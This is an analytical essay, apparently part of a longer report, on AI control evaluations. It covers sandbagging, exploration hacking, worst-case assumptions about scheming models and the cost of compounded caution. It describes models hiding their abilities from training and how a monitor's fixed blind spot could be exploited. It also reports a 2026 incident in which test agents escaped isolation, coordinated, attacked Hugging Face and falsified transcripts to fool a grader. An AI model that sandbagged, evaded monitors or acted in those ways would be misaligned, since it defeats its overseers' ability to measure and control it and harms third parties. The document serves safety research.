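An early test of the assumption used password-locked models, which perform well on a task only if the prompt contains a password. Experimenters can use the password to measure the hidden ability directly, then see how much of it training recovers without the password. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues did this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), using models of about 7 billion parameters. The tasks were programming, mathematics, finding faults in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice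 exam covering many subjects.

On tasks with long answers, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model less information and is easier to memorise. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model and contained many errors, the trained models outperformed that weaker model but did worse than they could with the password, no matter how many demonstrations they received. On finding faults in code, even training on good demonstrations left the models far below their performance with the password.

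*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a harder test, led by the UK's AI Security Institute. One team built five models, two of which sandbagged on at least one task, and a second team had to find out which models sandbagged. The second team misjudged four of the five when it could only prompt the models, read their output and inspect their internals, and three of the five when it could also train them.

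Recovering the hidden ability was easier than detecting that a model was hiding it. Both sandbagging models regained full performance on a task after the researchers trained them repeatedly on one correct demonstration of it. The researchers established this for one of the models only after the game, because the investigators had run out of time to set up training on tasks that use software tools.

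However, whether a demonstration worked depended on the task it came from. One of the sandbagging models, Cedar, underperformed across many tasks, and a demonstration from a science exam raised its score on a set of computer-security puzzles by 17 percentage points. The other, Oak, underperformed only on those puzzles. A demonstration from a collection of reasoning problems raised Oak's score on the reasoning problems by 7 points but did not raise its score on the security puzzles. Greenblatt's team had found that demonstrations from one part of a locked subject usually unlocked the rest, but Oak's result is a reason not to rely on that. If a red team can demonstrate only something similar to the attack it cares about, the model's skill at the attack itself may stay hidden.

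### When the model generates its own examples

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. This can make a model more skilled than the best demonstrator, which a red team needs if the model might attack more skilfully than any human could demonstrate. But because the model produces its own training data, training can't reinforce an approach the model never tries.

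In exploration hacking, a model exploits this dependence by deliberately controlling what it tries during training so that it can influence the result. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and training encourages or discourages each attempt according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If four attempts earn 0, 0, 1 and 0, the average is 0.25, and training favours the one that succeeded. If all four earn 0, every difference is zero, and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

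A model has to underperform very consistently to keep an ability hidden through training. If it let through one good attempt in every thousand, 100,000 attempts would still contain about a hundred successes for training to reinforce. Greenblatt's team found that reinforcement learning often recovered most of the hidden ability when the model's visible performance started out good enough. It failed in mathematics, where visible performance was so poor that the model rarely produced a correct solution.

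Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, showed that a model built to hide its ability can do so consistently enough to resist reinforcement learning. They used a 14-billion-parameter model that passed about 65% of the test cases on a programming benchmark normally and about 20% when hiding its ability. Reinforcement learning barely changed the lower score in the versions with the strongest tendency to hide, but raised it to two or three times its initial level in versions with a weaker tendency. On a set of biology questions, reinforcement learning lowered the accuracy of a model that was hiding its knowledge, although correct answers earned a reward. The same model improved in situations where it wasn't hiding its knowledge.

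Supervised training on demonstrations then recovered the ability that reinforcement learning had missed. On the biology questions, ten steps of training on demonstrations from a set of 2,560 raised accuracy from 80% to 98%. On the programming benchmark, the weaker version recovered after about 80 steps and the stronger one after about 100. The programming demonstrations came from a model less than a third the size, and the researchers had kept only the good ones. So a red team may be able to use a smaller, trusted model to produce demonstrations, as long as someone can tell which ones are good.

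Jang and colleagues also checked whether existing frontier models engage in exploration hacking without special training. It was rare when they told models only that they were undergoing reinforcement learning. When they also supplied a motive and a strategy for underperforming, the accuracy of one model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, fell by as much as 58 points. In another experiment, 12 models could find information about their training in files. An AI judge classed 17.9% of responses as exploration hacking when the files contained the least information and 23.3% when they contained the most. Many models reasoned about their training without acting on it. This is reassuring about the models available by early 2026 but may not hold for later ones.

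Defenders of control evaluations propose combining supervised training with reinforcement learning. Human experts, helped by trusted AI systems, would first write varied demonstrations, and reinforcement learning would then improve on them. Meanwhile, the red team would keep adding supervised examples, made by slightly altering the model's own actions, so that the model has to consider actions it might have avoided. Shlegeris adds, in Redwood Research's essay on conservative assumptions, that the tasks should lead smoothly from the model's initial performance to the target.

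Finer scoring should also help. Jang's team found that resistance was harder to sustain on programming tasks with several tests per problem than on multiple-choice questions, because different attempts pass different tests and so earn different rewards. All these remedies require someone who can supply, or at least recognise, a better action.

### Plans and methods that nobody can demonstrate

That requirement is hardest to meet for high-level planning. Examples are scarce, the model has a reason to withhold its best plans, and it is hard to tell in advance which plans are good.

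Shlegeris describes a related difficulty. A model may need only a few insights to defeat the safeguards, and once a developer has trained it on those, there are no others left for testing whether the model could have found them unaided. He suggests training on less important strategic skills, testing on analogous skills that seem about as hard, or extrapolating from how performance changes across models. These methods estimate planning ability rather than measure it directly.

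Control evaluations mostly avoid the problem by having people do the planning. This works only if human plans are about as good as the model's, and they might not be if the model's abilities differ in kind from human ones. The model might have far-from-human methods, which people would neither use nor think of. Since people can't demonstrate such methods, the model can be fairly sure that no human demonstration will contain them, and it can avoid them during reinforcement learning with little risk. A grader that gives partial credit for sensible-looking steps may not reward these methods either.

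Safeguards may be weakest against unfamiliar attack methods, because people design safeguards around known threats and human reviewers may not recognise new ones. The skills a red team is most likely to miss could therefore be among the most dangerous, so it is unsafe to assume that a missed skill would change the success rate only slightly.

One proposed remedy is to give only the red team access to experts who work in a very unusual way, such as people with an uncommon approach to computer security. They needn't be better than other experts. The blue team then has to build safeguards that withstand an approach its own experts don't use, much as real safeguards might have to withstand a method that no human uses. If, for example, a conventional red team succeeds 4% of the time and the unusual experts succeed 9% of the time, the developer learns that its safeguards depend heavily on the attacker's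 style, and it should worry about styles it hasn't tried. If both teams succeed 4% of the time, that is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't put an upper limit on how often a model could succeed, because even unusual experts may have more in common with other experts than with a language model.

Another remedy is to simulate an ability that is hard to bring out. For example, a developer who suspects that a model knows of an unpublished flaw in widely used software can set up a stand-in task, describe a comparable flaw in the prompt, and see whether the model can learn to exploit it. This covers only abilities that the developer already suspects.

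### Training that teaches instead of revealing

Training can also err in the opposite direction, by giving the red team's model skills that the deployed model lacks. This is called over-elicitation, and it makes the evaluation more conservative than necessary.

In the auditing study's game of noughts and crosses, for example, the computer opponent always played the same way, so a model trained on one winning game could repeat the moves and win again. Most models scored close to 100% after one demonstration, but those scores show almost nothing about how well they could play before the demonstration.

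Oak is a less clear-cut case. The password raised its score on the security puzzles by 13 points, but training on one demonstration raised it by about 35. If the password restored Oak's full ability, training taught it new skill worth about 22 points. However, even with the password, Oak scored 8% below the model it was built from on the reasoning problems, so the password may not have restored everything, and part of the 22 points could be ability the original model already had. Training also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, including one by 10 points on the science exam, so Taylor and colleagues could not treat a rise as proof of sandbagging.

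For some skills, a test that involves training is nearly useless. Control research often makes the pessimistic assumption that a model can attack at a precisely chosen low rate, such as once in 10,000 opportunities. Shlegeris points out that a neural network can easily represent such a rule, so a developer that trains a model to follow it will probably succeed. That success would be weak evidence of whether the model could have kept to that rate without that training.

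*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) tries to distinguish mathematically between training that brings out a hidden skill and training that teaches a new one. The two cases can look identical before training, and performance can improve with more data in both. The paper notes that a skill the model already has may need very little data to bring out, so a developer could treat a large gain from a few examples as a sign that the skill was already there. This sign can mislead, because in noughts and crosses one example was enough to teach a winning sequence.

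Ideally, training would make a model try its best without increasing its ability. The developers of control evaluations call this an open problem and aren't sure the idea makes sense. It may be possible to avoid the problem by bringing out ability without training. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of four models when they answered honestly and when they sandbagged by following a prompt to answer wrongly. They then switched off a small share of each model's attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text. They chose the heads whose links to related heads had weakened most when the model sandbagged.

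Switching off the selected heads restored more of the four models' suppressed performance than switching off comparable heads chosen at random did on average. This held under all four methods of grouping the heads, and accuracy on honest answers never fell by more than 1.25 points. Switching off heads seems less likely than further training to teach a model a new skill. But the method needs honest answers for comparison, and a developer wouldn't know which of a real schemer's answers were honest. It also depends on a property of the model's internals, a dependence the sample-efficiency assumption was meant to avoid.

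### Built models and natural ones

Niyigaba and colleagues distinguish sandbagging that a developer creates for study from sandbagging that arises from a model's own objectives. All the recovery figures above come from models that researchers built or instructed to underperform.

Training may bring out hidden ability more easily in models built to hide it than in models that scheme naturally. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their models could follow a simple rule about when to hide their ability, whereas a natural schemer's behaviour might depend on its situation in much more complicated ways. They had also trained the hidden skills specially, which may have made those skills easier to bring out. In a small experiment with simple mathematical functions, models that had hidden their ability from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to reveal it as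 models that had learned to hide it later.

Taylor's team suggests that a natural schemer might also respond to elicitation by performing well wherever it recognises that it is in training and continuing to sandbag elsewhere. Supervised training would then appear to succeed without revealing what the model can do on other tasks.

In other respects, models built to underperform may be harder to restore to full ability than natural schemers. Jang's team trained one model to underperform on a programming benchmark and instructed another to do so. Under reinforcement learning, the instructed model recovered within 100 steps, while the trained one kept underperforming for more than 500. A natural schemer that has to work out its strategy as it goes may be closer to the instructed model, and its reasoning may reveal that strategy.

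A deliberately built model that resists a training method is better evidence than one that yields to it. Jang's models show that a 14-billion-parameter network can withstand at least one standard form of reinforcement learning, so that kind of training can't by itself guarantee that a model has shown its full ability. Single demonstrations worked on Cedar and Oak, but those are only two models. Even if natural schemers were drawn at random from the same population, two successes in two attempts would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a method that fails on up to 78% of them (1 − √0.05), and natural schemers may not resemble that population.

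### The effect on the slack

A failure to bring out a model's full ability can affect two terms in the bound on risk. If the red team could have written better demonstrations but didn't, the shortfall is part of the search gap, g. If no training available to the red team would have brought the skill out, the shortfall reduces the slack, a. Over-elicitation increases the slack if the new skills improve the red team's best attack.

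Suppose the deployed model's best attack would succeed 6% of the time. If the red team has only reinforcement learning and the model resists the training, the best attack it can build might succeed only 2% of the time, which gives a slack of −4 points. With good demonstrations, the red team might bring out the full 6% and teach the model enough to reach 9%, for a slack of +3. But if the deployed model also had a method very unlike human ones that succeeded 15% of the time, the slack would be 9 − 15 = −6, even though training had taught the test model something new. The red team can't tell these last two cases apart, because it sees only its own success rate, which is 9% in both.

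Benchmark results don't directly give the size of the slack either. An attack might have five steps, all of which the model must get right. Its chance on each might be 80% when it holds back and 98% when it doesn't, the same figures as on the biology questions. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time when the model holds back (0.8⁵) and 90% when it doesn't (0.98⁵). Underestimating the model by 18 points on each step would then mean underestimating the attack's success rate by 57 points. If a monitor would stop the attack anyway, the same 18 points might make no difference.

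For attacks that people can demonstrate well, the experiments support the claim that the slack in execution shouldn't be far below zero, provided that the model can't gradient hack and the demonstrations are numerous enough, come from the same kind of task as the test, and are at least as good as the model's own best work. For attacks that people can't demonstrate, neither the experiments nor the sample-efficiency assumption establishes even the sign of the slack, so a developer who calls a test of such attacks conservative is asserting this without support.

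## Assuming the worst about the model, and what that costs

A developer who can't measure some property of a model can assume the worst about that property and test the safeguards on that basis. Control researchers do this for most of what a scheming model would need, except the skill to carry out an attack. The practice adds a safety margin only while the real model is weaker than the assumed one.

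### Six assumptions and the case for them

In Redwood Research's essay on conservative assumptions, Shlegeris lists what his own work has often taken for granted about the model:

- It is constantly trying to get past the safety measures.
- It is very good at planning how to do so, and can plan without leaving any readable trace.
- All its copies can follow one coordinated strategy.
- It knows exactly which measures are in use and a lot about the inputs it will receive.
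- Its copies can settle on the same signal without communicating.
- It can act at a precisely chosen low rate, such as once in 10,000 opportunities.

Unseen planning would take place inside the network. Language models often reason by writing out intermediate steps, which a monitor can read, but they don't need written steps for some tasks that people find hard. Shlegeris thinks a model might also plan an attack without writing it down. Developers might also build models that reason at length in an internal form, or one copy of a model might write down a disguised plan that later ends up in the other copies' training data. He finds it fairly implausible that a model would hide its planning in a code within its written reasoning.

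Choosing the same signal matters when a developer uses one copy of a model to check another's work. The copies could cheat if they both knew a sign that meant "let this through" and people didn't notice it. Game theorists call an option that people converge on without talking a Schelling point. For example, two friends who lose each other in a strange city might both go to the main railway station. Shlegeris is very unsure how good models as clever as top human experts would be at converging on a signal this way. The task doesn't look especially hard, but nothing in ordinary training obviously teaches it. The copies might not need the skill if one of them could pass the others a message as short as a password.

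He justifies making all these assumptions on the grounds that each is plausible and that training a model not to scheme may remove the incompetent schemers and leave the competent ones. A surviving schemer would then be more likely to have several of these abilities together.

Still, Shlegeris doesn't think that most of the risk comes from models for which every assumption holds. The earliest dangerous models may be too incoherent to satisfy them all, and he wants other research to address those models. He thinks it plausible that later schemers will have all the listed abilities while control is still useful, and that far more powerful schemers will follow them.

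His other reason is that these properties are harder to test than the ability to carry out a given plan. A developer can find out whether a model can write subtly flawed code by training it on many such tasks and grading the results. The same approach fails for silent signals, as it does for low attack rates, because training copies to agree on a signal may teach them a skill they lacked. Shlegeris expects that, without a substantial research advance, developers will have to rely on little more than a model's general performance.

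Pessimism also makes a safety argument harder to rig. If a developer may argue that its model is bad at coordinating, it can run many weak experiments and report only the favourable ones, perhaps without meaning to mislead. If each of 20 independent experiments has a 5% chance of wrongly suggesting that the model can't coordinate, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Under the pessimistic rule, such results make no difference. Shlegeris originally hoped that regulators could simply require a test that follows this rule. He now thinks the rule simplifies regulation less than he had believed, because somebody still has to decide which models to trust.

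The six assumptions don't include unlimited skill at carrying out attacks. Shlegeris expects that there will eventually be superintelligent systems that no safeguard could contain, but he thinks that other systems will come first that are very dangerous, extremely useful and still controllable. It would be more cautious not to build or deploy any very capable model that might be misaligned, but he prefers control because he thinks it is much more achievable in the political situation he expects. He has proposed the name "black-box plan-conservative control evaluations" to make clear what these evaluations are conservative about.

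### Kerckhoffs's principle

Shlegeris compares these assumptions with a rule from cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century cryptographer, held that a cipher should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The mathematician Claude Shannon stated this as "the enemy knows the system". Redwood Research's essay also repeats a story from the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, in which a former official at the US National Security Agency said that designers there assumed the first unit of any new device went straight to the Kremlin.

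Shlegeris points out that the analogy is imperfect because developers may control what reaches their models much better than the United States controlled what reached the Kremlin. A developer chooses the training data and can keep some documents off the network that its agents use. If the developer does this well, assuming full knowledge is more pessimistic for a model than for a foreign intelligence service, and it leaves a larger margin for error.

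The analogy is also weak because a cipher's security rests on a key, a short secret that the owner can replace. A cryptographer can calculate how long an enemy would need to try every possible key. Few safeguards have anything similar. The nearest equivalent is choosing at random which outputs people will inspect. This still works against a model that knows staff inspect 1% of its outputs, as long as it doesn't know which 1%. A monitor with a fixed blind spot has no such secret, so a model that knows about the blind spot may get past the monitor every time.

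Kerckhoffs's principle concerns only what an enemy knows, so it gives no reason to assume that copies of a model can coordinate silently or attack exactly once in 10,000 opportunities.

### Coordination in the Hugging Face incident

Whether an assumption is pessimistic depends on what models can do at the time. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for skill at computer security attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

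The agents coordinated extensively. They assigned one another tasks, named an owner for shared work and set rules for vetoing risky steps. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results would help the others. When the attack began, 533 agents had been using the message board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot.

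So a developer can no longer treat as merely pessimistic the assumption that many copies of a model would work together against the rules if they could exchange messages. The incident gives much weaker support to the stronger assumption in Shlegeris's list, that all copies follow one strategy. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but only a small share used the board. Wijk and colleagues also describe failed rules and conflicts between agents. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and then went ahead. A researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain some of their behaviour. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and those analyses may have exaggerated how well the attackers coordinated.

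The agents communicated through text that investigators could later read, so the incident provides little evidence about silent coordination. In one small episode that is relevant, two agents each thought of creating a personal mailbox on the board, about five hours apart and, the investigators believe, independently. But one labelled its directory a mailbox and the other an inbox, and nobody left a message in the first. A secret signal would require agents to choose the same name, and these two did not. This is only one pair of agents, though, and neither was trying to match the other.

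The agents were also far from knowing exactly which measures were in use. Within hours they had a way to produce answers that would have earned a passing score, but they held back from relying on it because they thought the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI had not built that check, and the agents spent much of their later effort trying to fool it. Assuming that they knew all the measures would therefore have been pessimistic in this case, at least for the first few days.

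The agents' intent varied little. They often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this very rarely stopped them. One agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out, and another took part but avoided actions that could have shut down Hugging Face's machines. Since the agents planned in readable text and did not try to attack only rarely, the incident does not show whether they could have hidden their planning or attacked at a precise low rate.

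A worst-case assumption stops providing slack once it becomes true. Suppose a red team's attack succeeds 4% of the time when the model's copies act alone, 6% when they can exchange messages, and 9% when they coordinate perfectly and silently. The developer reports the 9%. If the copies would in fact act alone, the slack is 5 percentage points. If they would exchange messages, it is 3, and if they could coordinate silently, it is zero. With 6 points of other error, as in the first worked example, the bound on the risk rises from 10% to 12% to 15%. The reported result is 9% in all three cases, so the developer would not notice the change from the test alone.

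The incident also suggests that the usual assumption about coordination may not be pessimistic enough. Control researchers assume that copies follow a common plan, and measure how well the model executes it. In July, the agents also pooled their work. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a very long run. If so, a test that runs one copy at a time may underestimate the skill of a large group, and control evaluations are supposed to measure skill rather than assume it. The slack could then be negative. The investigators couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. During the period they studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the scoring program.

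### How pessimism compounds

If a developer makes several pessimistic assumptions at once, the result can be far more pessimistic than any of them. Environmental scientists have argued about this for decades, because they often estimate a health risk by multiplying uncertain quantities, such as a pollutant's concentration, how much of it people take in, and how strongly it causes cancer. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, also calls this effect "creeping safety".

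The size of the effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let the risk R be the product of n independent factors,

R = X₁ × X₂ × … × Xₙ

and let each factor be lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows the familiar bell curve. Let μᵢ be the mean of ln Xᵢ, and let σ be its standard deviation, the same for every factor. The 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above its mean, so setting every factor at its 95th percentile gives

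ln R = μ₁ + … + μₙ + 1.645nσ

Independent uncertainties partly cancel, so the standard deviation of ln R is only √n × σ. The estimate therefore lies 1.645nσ / (√n × σ) = 1.645√n standard deviations above the mean. Its percentile is Φ(1.645√n), where Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given point.

| Factors set at their 95th percentile | Percentile of the product | Chance that the estimate is too low | Chance according to the shortcut 0.05ⁿ |
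|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95th | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 99th | 1 in 100 | 1 in 400 |
| 3 | 99.8th | 1 in 460 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 4 | 99.95th | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 5 | 99.99th | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3.2 million |

The last column shows a mistake that *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (Finkel, 1989) found in complaints about American regulators. The final estimate can be too low even if only one factor is too low, because that factor's true value can be far enough above its assumed value to outweigh the rest. Critics overlooked this when they multiplied together the 5% chances that each factor was too low.

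Percentiles don't show how large the overestimate is, so *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) also uses the ratio of the estimate to the value at the intended percentile. If the 95th percentile of each of three factors is 3 times its median, multiplying those percentiles gives an estimate 27 times the median risk. The true 95th percentile of the product is only 3^√3, or 6.7, times the median, so the estimate is 4 times as high as intended. If the factors are more uncertain, with 95th percentiles 10 times their medians, the estimate is about 19 times as high as intended, although it lies at the 99.8th percentile in both cases. Cullen also examined five more complex published analyses and found that compounding was dramatic in some cases and less notable in others.

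Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, found this problem in the rules for Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. The Environmental Protection Agency had openly decided that no more than 5–10% of the people exposed to a site should face a cancer risk above its goal. It then instructed assessors to combine conservative assumptions in a way that led to much stricter clean-ups than this decision required.

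The figures in the table assume that the factors are independent and equally uncertain. If one factor's σ is five times that of each of the other two, the combined estimate reaches only the 98.7th percentile. Correlation also lowers the percentile. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of three equally uncertain factors, the combined estimate lies at the 97.8th percentile, and with perfect correlation it lies at the 95th, so the conservative assumptions do not compound.

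Worst-case assumptions about a model are likely to be correlated in control, because a model that can plan without leaving a trace is probably also better than average at coordinating and at guessing the safeguards. If six assumptions were independent and each had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be only 12%. If they depend mostly on general ability, that chance could be much closer to 70%. Shlegeris's point about training that leaves only competent schemers is an argument for correlation, but his view that the earliest dangerous models may lack some of these abilities suggests that the correlation isn't perfect.

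The formula is also hard to apply to control because Shlegeris's assumptions aren't percentiles. For instance, he assumes perfect choice of signals, not the level of skill that a model has a 5% chance of exceeding. Together, his assumptions may be very cautious, but nobody can calculate how much they compound until someone estimates how likely models are to have each level of skill.

Compounding also doesn't account for a factor that the assessor leaves out. In the example where the estimate is 27 times the median, suppose the calculation omits a fourth factor that multiplies the risk by 10, such as staff skipping a step of the safety procedure. The estimate doesn't change, but it now lies at only about the 80th percentile of the true risk. The three cautious factors still provide some protection, but they weren't chosen to cover the fourth.

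Finkel argues for keeping conservative assumptions because overestimates in some places may make up for omissions in others. His examples of omissions include the steam of a hot shower, from which people may take in more of a chemical than from drinking the water. He admits that it is unsatisfying to reach a sensible answer through errors that happen to offset each other. Relying on such errors is also risky in AI control, because a schemer would look for the omitted factor.

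### The costs of excess caution

The most obvious drawback of pessimistic assumptions is that a developer may reject a safe system. Suppose it deploys a model only when the measured risk is below 5%. If pessimistic assumptions turn a true 3% into a measured 8%, it rejects a model that met its standard. *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, an appendix to a US National Academies report, defends accepting such errors. It gives the analogy of a traveller who doesn't know whether she will meet a 20-minute queue at the airport or none. She allows 20 minutes rather than the average, because missing the plane is worse than waiting. The appendix limits this caution to scientifically plausible assumptions, the standard Shlegeris also applies to his own.

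The appendix adds that an estimate may be less cautious than it looks. When a quantity is very uncertain, a few very high possible values can pull the average far above the median. If the median is X and the standard error is a factor of ten in either direction, the average is 14X and the 90th percentile is only a little higher, at 19X. This reply works well for very small risks. It is weaker in control, where the quantity is often a probability of several per cent, because a probability can't exceed 1, which limits how far high values can raise the average.

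Rejecting a system can also increase risk, because a developer that turns down one set of safeguards may pick a worse one. This is more likely when some options are judged more pessimistically than others. Finkel warns that a regulator may compare two risk estimates without knowing that one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being too low and the other a 1 in 10 chance. The regulator may then spend its money on the smaller risk. In AI control, pessimistic assumptions can lead developers to undervalue useful measures in the same way.

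Inspection before deployment is an example. Suppose a developer inspects 100 of a model's outputs before letting it do 10,000 tasks, would recognise any attack it saw, and has no other safeguard. A model that can choose its attack rate precisely would attack about once in 2,200 outputs, and would then pass the inspection and later succeed about 95% of the time. A model that can't keep its rate below 2% would pass the inspection only 13% of the time. Inspection therefore looks nearly worthless if the developer assumes the model has precise control over its attack rate, but it works very well if that assumption is false. Since inspection also takes little effort, dropping it because of the pessimistic result could be a serious mistake.

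In Redwood Research's essay, Shlegeris names three kinds of measure that are affected in this way: behavioural testing before deployment, simple detectors that read a model's internals, and the use of one untrusted model to monitor another. He recommends putting most of the effort into the conservative assumptions, then giving these measures some extra weight by judgement. This keeps useful measures in the plan, but such a judgement can't go into a risk calculation.

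The Hugging Face incident is some reason not to put too much weight on monitoring by another model. Wijk and colleagues analysed the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents. It often uncritically took the side of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case its summary did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. They saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

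Pessimism can also mean assuming that the model makes unrealistic calculations, like the one that needed graphics processors to find the best attack rate. Shlegeris defends assuming the best available strategy partly because that choice is the hardest to manipulate, even by accident. If the developer could choose a more "realistic" strategy for the attacker, it could choose one that its safeguards happen to stop. A compromise would be to report results for both strategies, with the result for the optimal one as the official figure. The gap between them would show how much of the measured risk depends on calculations that no model is likely to make.

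Fixed pessimism can also discourage research. Finkel observes that if a regulator always uses the animal study with the highest estimate of cancer risk, a company has almost no reason to pay for another study, because a new one could raise the estimate but never lower it. Similarly, under a rule of always assuming perfect coordination, a developer would gain nothing by finding out how well its models coordinate, so the slack in the assumption would remain unmeasured. But if the rule rewarded such findings, developers could again select the favourable ones. One answer would be to let an independent body run the experiments and decide in advance which results will count, like the impartial green team that Soto proposes.

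Shlegeris doubts most that companies will comply. He once valued pessimistic assumptions largely because they would let a company show outsiders clearly that its system was safe. He now thinks companies are unlikely to do this, because they all consider this much caution too expensive and he expects less from regulation than he used to. If AI surpasses human abilities within five years of his writing, he thinks it more than 50% likely that no leading company will follow a plan that clear evidence shows would keep catastrophic risk below 1% a year. Soto says researchers' hours and calendar time are the scarcest resources at AI companies, and wants an evaluation process that uses little of either. Companies also have more reason to weaken or work around safeguards that are expensive to run.

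Shlegeris still thinks about half of AI control research should make these assumptions, although he is less enthusiastic than he was a year earlier. He would consider it reasonable to require all of the assumptions if companies or governments had the political will to demand clear evidence that the risk is below 1%. Splitting the research this way makes sense if nobody knows which models will arrive first, because safeguards for a clumsy schemer may fail against a competent one, and a company under pressure may never adopt the safeguards designed for a competent one.

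### Harm without scheming

Models may also do harm without scheming, and *Extending control evaluations to non-scheming threats* proposes that evaluations cover this. The Hugging Face incident is a possible example. The investigators had an AI system classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it classified 97 as wanting access to the scoring program or information about it. When agents falsified parts of their transcripts, their written reasoning was always about fooling that program, not people. They pursued a goal that their developers had not intended, strategically and partly in secret, but Wijk and colleagues do not report a longer-term plan against OpenAI.

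Assuming constant intent to subvert the safeguards covers much of this. If the red team has tried every kind of behaviour open to the model and picked the most harmful, it doesn't matter why a model would behave that way. But in practice, a red team that imagines a careful schemer may never try having hundreds of copies attack openly at once, which could overwhelm the people who review alerts. The red team may also be looking for the wrong outcome. A test designed around theft of the model's own parameters would not count an attack on another company to find clues about a scoring program.

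How much such harm adds to the total risk depends on how often it occurs. In the earlier example, with a 10% chance of scheming and a 10% chance of catastrophe if the model schemes, scheming contributes 1 percentage point. If a model that doesn't scheme has a 2% chance of causing equal harm, it contributes 0.9 × 2%, or 1.8 points, and the total is 2.8%. A developer that considered only scheming would miss most of the risk. One that assumed the model was certain to scheme would estimate the risk at 10%, which is high enough to cover both sources but more than three times the true figure.

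## Numerical safety margins and how their size is chosen

A safety margin has a stated size, whereas the amount of protection a pessimistic assumption gives is usually unknown. Suppose a developer considers a 10% risk unacceptable and keeps a margin of 6 percentage points, so it deploys a model only if the measured attack success rate is 4% or less. In the first worked example, with no slack, the sampling error, search gap and transfer gap add up to 6 points, so this margin would be just large enough. If they added up to 9 points, the developer could deploy a model with a risk of up to 13% under the same margin.

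A developer can also set a margin in terms of ability. If it judges that its safeguards could fail against a model able to complete 40-hour tasks, it might strengthen them once a model can complete 10-hour tasks, which gives a fourfold margin. Older fields have chosen the size of their margins based on measurements, convention, and schedule constraints.

### Measurement, convention and the schedule

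Structural engineers base many of their margins on measured variation. Under American codes for ordinary buildings, they multiply the weight of the structure by 1.2 and the weight of people and furniture by 1.6, then check that the beams can carry the total. People and furniture get the larger factor because their weight varies more.

The chance of failure that a safety factor leaves depends on how much the load and the strength vary. If both are lognormal, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.1 in their logarithms, the difference between the logarithms has a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.1²), or 0.22. When the typical strength is twice the typical load, the two are ln 2 / 0.22 = 3.1 standard deviations apart, and the structure has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If both standard deviations are doubled, the same factor of two leaves about a 1 in 16 chance of failure.

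Even after measurement, someone has to choose an acceptable chance of collapse. Engineers chose it largely by working out how safe the designs they already accepted were.

The 100-fold safety margin in toxicology began as a convention. To set a safe daily intake for a food additive, toxicologists traditionally divided the highest dose that did no observable harm to laboratory animals by 100. If that dose was 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the limit for people was 0.5. Lehman and Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed the factor in 1954. Toxicologists usually explain it as a factor of ten for the difference between animals and people, multiplied by another ten for differences among people.

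Researchers compared those round numbers with data only later. In 1993 the toxicologist Andrew Renwick proposed splitting the tenfold factor for differences between species into 4 for how the body absorbs and removes a chemical and 2.5 for how strongly it responds. If measurements show that people remove a chemical as fast as the test animals do, an assessor can replace the 4 with 1, and the overall factor falls from 100 to 25. Until someone collects such data, nobody knows whether a conventional margin is too large, too small or about right.

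A schedule can also set a margin, though people rarely admit it. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the breakup of the space shuttle Challenger after its launch in January 1986, describes how NASA certified the shuttle's main engines. NASA seems to have started with a rule from civil aviation. To approve an engine for a given running time, engineers had to run two sample engines for twice that long without a failure.

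Then inspectors found cracks in the turbine blades of a fuel pump, in one case after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit. Defenders of the limit called it conservative because one pump had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, and half of that is 1,900. Feynman replied that two other pumps that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. He added that NASA had stopped dividing by two, and that the crack found at 1,375 seconds could have formed at any time since the last clean inspection, at 1,100 seconds.

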